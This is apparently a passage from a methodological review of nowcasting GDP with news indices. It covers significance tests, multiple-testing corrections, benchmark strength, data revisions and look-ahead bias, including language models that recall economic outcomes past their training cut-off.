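Here $e_{0,j}$ is the benchmark's error in quarter $j$, $e_{1,j}$ is the error of the model with news, $m$ is the number of quarters in the window and $\hat\sigma$ scales the result by how much the differences normally vary. A positive value means the model with news was more accurate in that window. The threshold for significance is higher than in an ordinary test because, with many windows, at least one is more likely to look good by chance.

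Barbaglia and colleagues set the window to 20% of their test period, or about ten quarters. In Spain, Italy and France, most of the gains from news came in recessions. The German economy index probably did well because of the recession of 2011–13. In the United Kingdom, the economy index was significantly better than the benchmark only around 2015, and only at the shortest horizons.

One explanation for these gains is that news indices hardly change the nowcast in quiet years, when they stay close to their average. The evidence doesn't support the more complicated explanation that bad news affects growth more strongly than good news. When Barbaglia and colleagues gave positive and negative values of an index separate coefficients, the forecasts were about as accurate as before.

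In their American study, Barbaglia and colleagues similarly found that the economy and financial sector indices significantly predicted average GDP growth, but no index significantly predicted median growth. They suggest that the 2008–09 crisis may explain this, since extreme quarters affect an average much more than a median.

A gain that occurs only in recessions can still be valuable. But a test period with two recessions provides only two examples of it, and a forecaster does not know in advance when the next recession will start. The fluctuation test is also limited, because each window contains only about ten quarters and mixes a short recession with the quarters around it.

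### Many indices, countries and horizons

If an economist tests six useless and unrelated indices at the 5% level, there is a 26% chance that at least one will be significant. With 30 indices, the chance is 79%.

Two common corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false discovery. With six tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results. For the $j$-th smallest of $S$ p-values, it calculates

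$$p_j^{\text{adj}}=\min\left(1,\;p_j\,\frac{S}{j}\right)$$

and then lowers any adjusted value that is higher than one further down the list.

Barbaglia and colleagues corrected the p-values in their whole-period regressions for the number of horizons, of which there were 69 for American GDP, but not for the number of topics. Applying the two methods to their six indices for Spanish nowcasts gives these values for the best three:

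| Index | Original p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.012 | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| Monetary policy | 0.021 | 0.105 | 0.063 |
| Financial sector | 0.039 | 0.156 | 0.078 |

None of them remains significant at the 5% level. If the correction covers all 30 combinations of topic and country, the lowest Benjamini–Hochberg adjusted p-value is 0.17. Yet eight of the 30 original p-values were below 0.05, so news probably helped somewhere. The data are not sufficient to identify which index helped in which country.

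The average of the six forecasts does better. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction of its five p-values, one for each country, its nowcast gains remain significant at the 5% level in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom.

#### One test for all horizons

The multi-horizon test, published by Quaedvlieg in 2021, deals with the number of forecast dates in another way. For each date $h$, it takes the average difference $\bar d_h$ between the squared errors of the benchmark and those of the model with news. It then combines them into one figure:

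$$\bar d=\sum_h w_h\,\bar d_h$$

With equal weights $w_h$, this is the average gain over all the dates. A large gain on one date can therefore outweigh losses on others, and a significant result does not show on which dates news helped. Barbaglia et al. and Babii et al. both use this test, which does not correct for trying several topics, countries or models.

A significance test also cannot make up for a lack of data. One of Babii and colleagues' models nowcast each country separately and weighted the results by the country's share of GDP. Before the pandemic, its RMSE was 3.5% higher than the benchmark's on the first date, but 44% lower on the second and about 25% lower on the third. With only 16 quarters, even these reductions were not significant at the 10% level.

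Researchers may also try versions that they never publish, and no correction can account for these. Few studies disclose as much as Arunkumar and colleagues, who report all six versions of their nowcasting model and the order in which they tried them. They also admit that they had seen two alternatives' results on the test period before settling on one.

### Weak benchmarks

A news index that improves forecasts from a model without surveys may not help a forecaster who has surveys, because newspapers and surveys contain much of the same information.

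A benchmark can forecast poorly even when it uses a lot of data. Arunkumar and colleagues' model used eleven monthly series, but its RMSE for annualised GDP growth was 1.913, slightly worse than the 1.890 from always predicting average past growth. Without 2020 and 2021, the gap was wider, at 1.428 against 1.273. A small improvement on such a model would be weak evidence that text is useful.

They therefore also tested whether the text could correct professional nowcasts, including those of the New York Fed and the Atlanta Fed, and found that it could not. A study of news should likewise compare its nowcasts with average past growth, with a model that includes surveys and, where possible, with professional nowcasts from the same day.

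### Revised data

Using revised data can bias a comparison in either direction. Revisions usually make hard data more accurate, so a test that uses today's figures for past industrial output gives the benchmark an advantage that forecasters did not have, and may understate the value of news. But if a model with news also uses the revised figures, comparing it with professional nowcasts made at the time overstates its accuracy.

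A study that gives only a download date for its data probably used revised figures. The American study by Barbaglia and colleagues does better, because it has GDP vintages from December 1991 and its forecasts start in 2002. However, two of the three economic indices in its benchmark did not exist in 2002, so the benchmark was probably stronger than anything a forecaster could have used then. That would make news look less useful than it was.

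### Look-ahead bias in word lists, scaling and archives

Look-ahead bias occurs when a forecast for a past date uses information that was not available at the time. If an economist builds an index in 2015 from words such as "bail-out", it will seem to have detected the 2008 crisis early, though nobody would have chosen those words in 2006.

Choosing topics can cause a milder form of the same problem. The search terms for Barbaglia and colleagues' American financial sector index include "derivative", "lending" and "real estate". These are ordinary financial terms, but an economist choosing them before the test began in 2002 might have left out "real estate".

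The simplest way to keep hindsight out of a test is to use only quarters after the word list was published. Loughran and McDonald's list, for example, came out in 2011, so its words were chosen without knowledge of any quarter in a test that starts in 2012.

#### Scaling with later data

Index builders often subtract an index's average over the whole period and divide by its standard deviation over the same period. Suppose the average is always zero, but the standard deviation was 0.2 before 2008 and is 0.5 over the whole period. A value of −0.4 in 2005 was two standard deviations below average at the time, which might have led a forecaster to expect a recession. On a chart scaled with the whole period, the same value is only 0.8 standard deviations below average, so it no longer looks like a false alarm.

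Standardizing a news index with its full-sample average and standard deviation does no harm in an ordinary regression that the forecaster re-estimates for each nowcast, because the coefficient adjusts. It matters for recession thresholds, and for averages of several newspapers, because later volatility affects how much weight each newspaper gets. Computing the average and standard deviation for each nowcast from earlier data only avoids the problem.

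#### Archives that change later

An archive may have added a newspaper's 2008 articles only in 2012, so a test with today's archive uses text that forecasters could not have searched at the time. Choosing newspapers that cover the whole period also uses hindsight. Barbaglia and colleagues chose six American newspapers partly because they were available from 1980 to 2019, but a forecaster in 2002 could not have known which papers would last. The effect is probably small for large national papers and larger for local papers, many of which have closed. Dated copies of the archive avoid both problems.

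### Language models that remember the outcome

Look-ahead bias can also affect a language model that scores only old articles. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on earlier text might rate it as optimistic, while one that has learned about the 2008 crisis might rate it as negative. An index built with the second model would appear to have predicted the crisis.

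#### How much the models recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for past economic figures without giving it any data. GPT-4o's training text ends in October 2023. Its average error for quarterly GDP growth was 0.15 percentage points before that date and 0.95 points after it. For unemployment, the errors were 0.03 and 0.26 points.

When told to ignore everything after 2010, the model still correctly classified growth as above or below 2.5% in 98% of the post-2010 quarters that its training covered. It was right in only 40% of the quarters after its real training cut-off, although there were only about five of them. Removing dates from articles is not a reliable fix either, because the model could date sets of *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines almost perfectly.

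*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found weaker recall of GDP with another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. For the 2010s, the model's RMSE was 0.07 points for unemployment but 1.07 points for annualised GDP growth. The GDP error fell to 0.55 points when the researchers asked for the first published figure. The model's answers mixed first estimates with later revisions.

The model also showed signs of using information from later quarters when told not to. For the years since 1990, its estimate for a quarter tended to be about 0.16 points higher when growth in the following quarter beat professional forecasts by one point. Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the link appears only after controlling for current and past growth and for forecasters' expectations.

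Arunkumar and colleagues gave language models only the name of a quarter and asked whether GDP growth had been above 2%. Seven modern models had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.83, where 0.5 is random guessing. But some models trained only on text from before most of these quarters scored as high as 0.64, apparently because they associated certain dates or periods with strong growth. Comparing a model with random guessing therefore overstates how much it memorized. Six of the seven modern models still did significantly better than the models trained on earlier text.

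#### Whether memory improves the forecasts

Memorized outcomes do not always make a model's nowcasts much more accurate. In Arunkumar and colleagues' main test, models whose training text could have included the outcomes had RMSEs between 3.4% lower and 0.9% higher than models trained only on earlier text. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance with only 50 quarters of data.

Studies of share prices also suggest a modest effect. In *DatedGPT* (2026), training on later text raised the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of a strategy based on one model from 3.20 to 3.65. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a model trained only on text available at the time achieved results comparable to those of leading models.

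The effect can be much larger when a model makes the forecast itself. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to imagine being in the past and forecast inflation. Those forecasts were about as good as existing benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were mostly inaccurate and out of date.

A language model's memory of later events probably influences its scores for articles less than its direct forecasts, but the risk remains. de Bondt and Sun's gain in accuracy from ChatGPT scores disappeared in 2023 and 2024, around the end of the model's training text. This may be entirely because the benchmarks' errors were unusually small in those years.

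#### Remedies

One remedy is to use a series of models, each trained only on text up to a different date. The ChronoGPT series has a model for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024, so an index builder can score an article from 2008 with the model whose training text ends in 2007. According to *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), the date limits make these models less capable than current ones. They are also small, and changing the model every January can make the index jump.

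Another option is to test only on quarters after the training cut-off. For GPT-4o, this leaves 12 quarters up to September 2026. With so few quarters and an error correlation of 0.9, a useless index could change the RMSE by around 13% by chance. A newer model leaves even fewer quarters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that such a short test can't confirm results from earlier years either, because real skill and memory would look too similar.

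The stated cut-off dates for language models' training data are also only approximate. The latest Federal Reserve document that Arunkumar and colleagues found in the main training text of the open model OLMo-2 was from November 2022, a year before the stated cut-off. Other models may have been trained on text from after their stated date, so it is safer to leave a gap between that date and the start of the test.

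The most reliable test is a live one, because a model cannot have memorised figures that do not yet exist. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four language models with web search forecast 16 American indicators every hour until each official release. Over six months, the models were roughly as accurate overall as professional forecasters. When the researchers let them continue for five days after a release, the forecasts moved to the official figure, so web search could easily spoil a test on past data. But six months include only about two quarters of GDP, so a live test of a GDP nowcast would take many years.

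If none of these is practical, the builder can test for memorization. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, first prompt a model for an outcome using only the date and the company's name, to see whether it has memorized the answer. They then test whether that memorization affects forecasts made from headlines. An index builder could do the same with quarters and GDP. It is simpler to build a second index with an old word list, which contains no memorized outcomes. If only the language model's index predicts a crisis, memorization is a likely reason.

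### A checklist for reading a reported gain

1. Count the quarters in the test, not the forecasts. With about 50 quarters, be cautious about any gain below 10%.
2. Look for results with and without 2020–21, and preferably without 2008–09 as well.
3. Find out when the gain occurred, from a fluctuation test or a chart of errors over time.
4. Multiply the numbers of indices, countries, horizons and models tried, and check which of these the correction for multiple testing covers.
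5. Check that the benchmark includes the surveys and hard data available on the day, and that it beats average past growth.
6. Check whether real-time vintages cover the whole test and which GDP release the nowcasts are compared with.
7. Compare the start of the test with the dates when the authors fixed the word list, the scaling and the set of newspapers.
8. If a language model scored the text, check whether its training text ends before the test begins.
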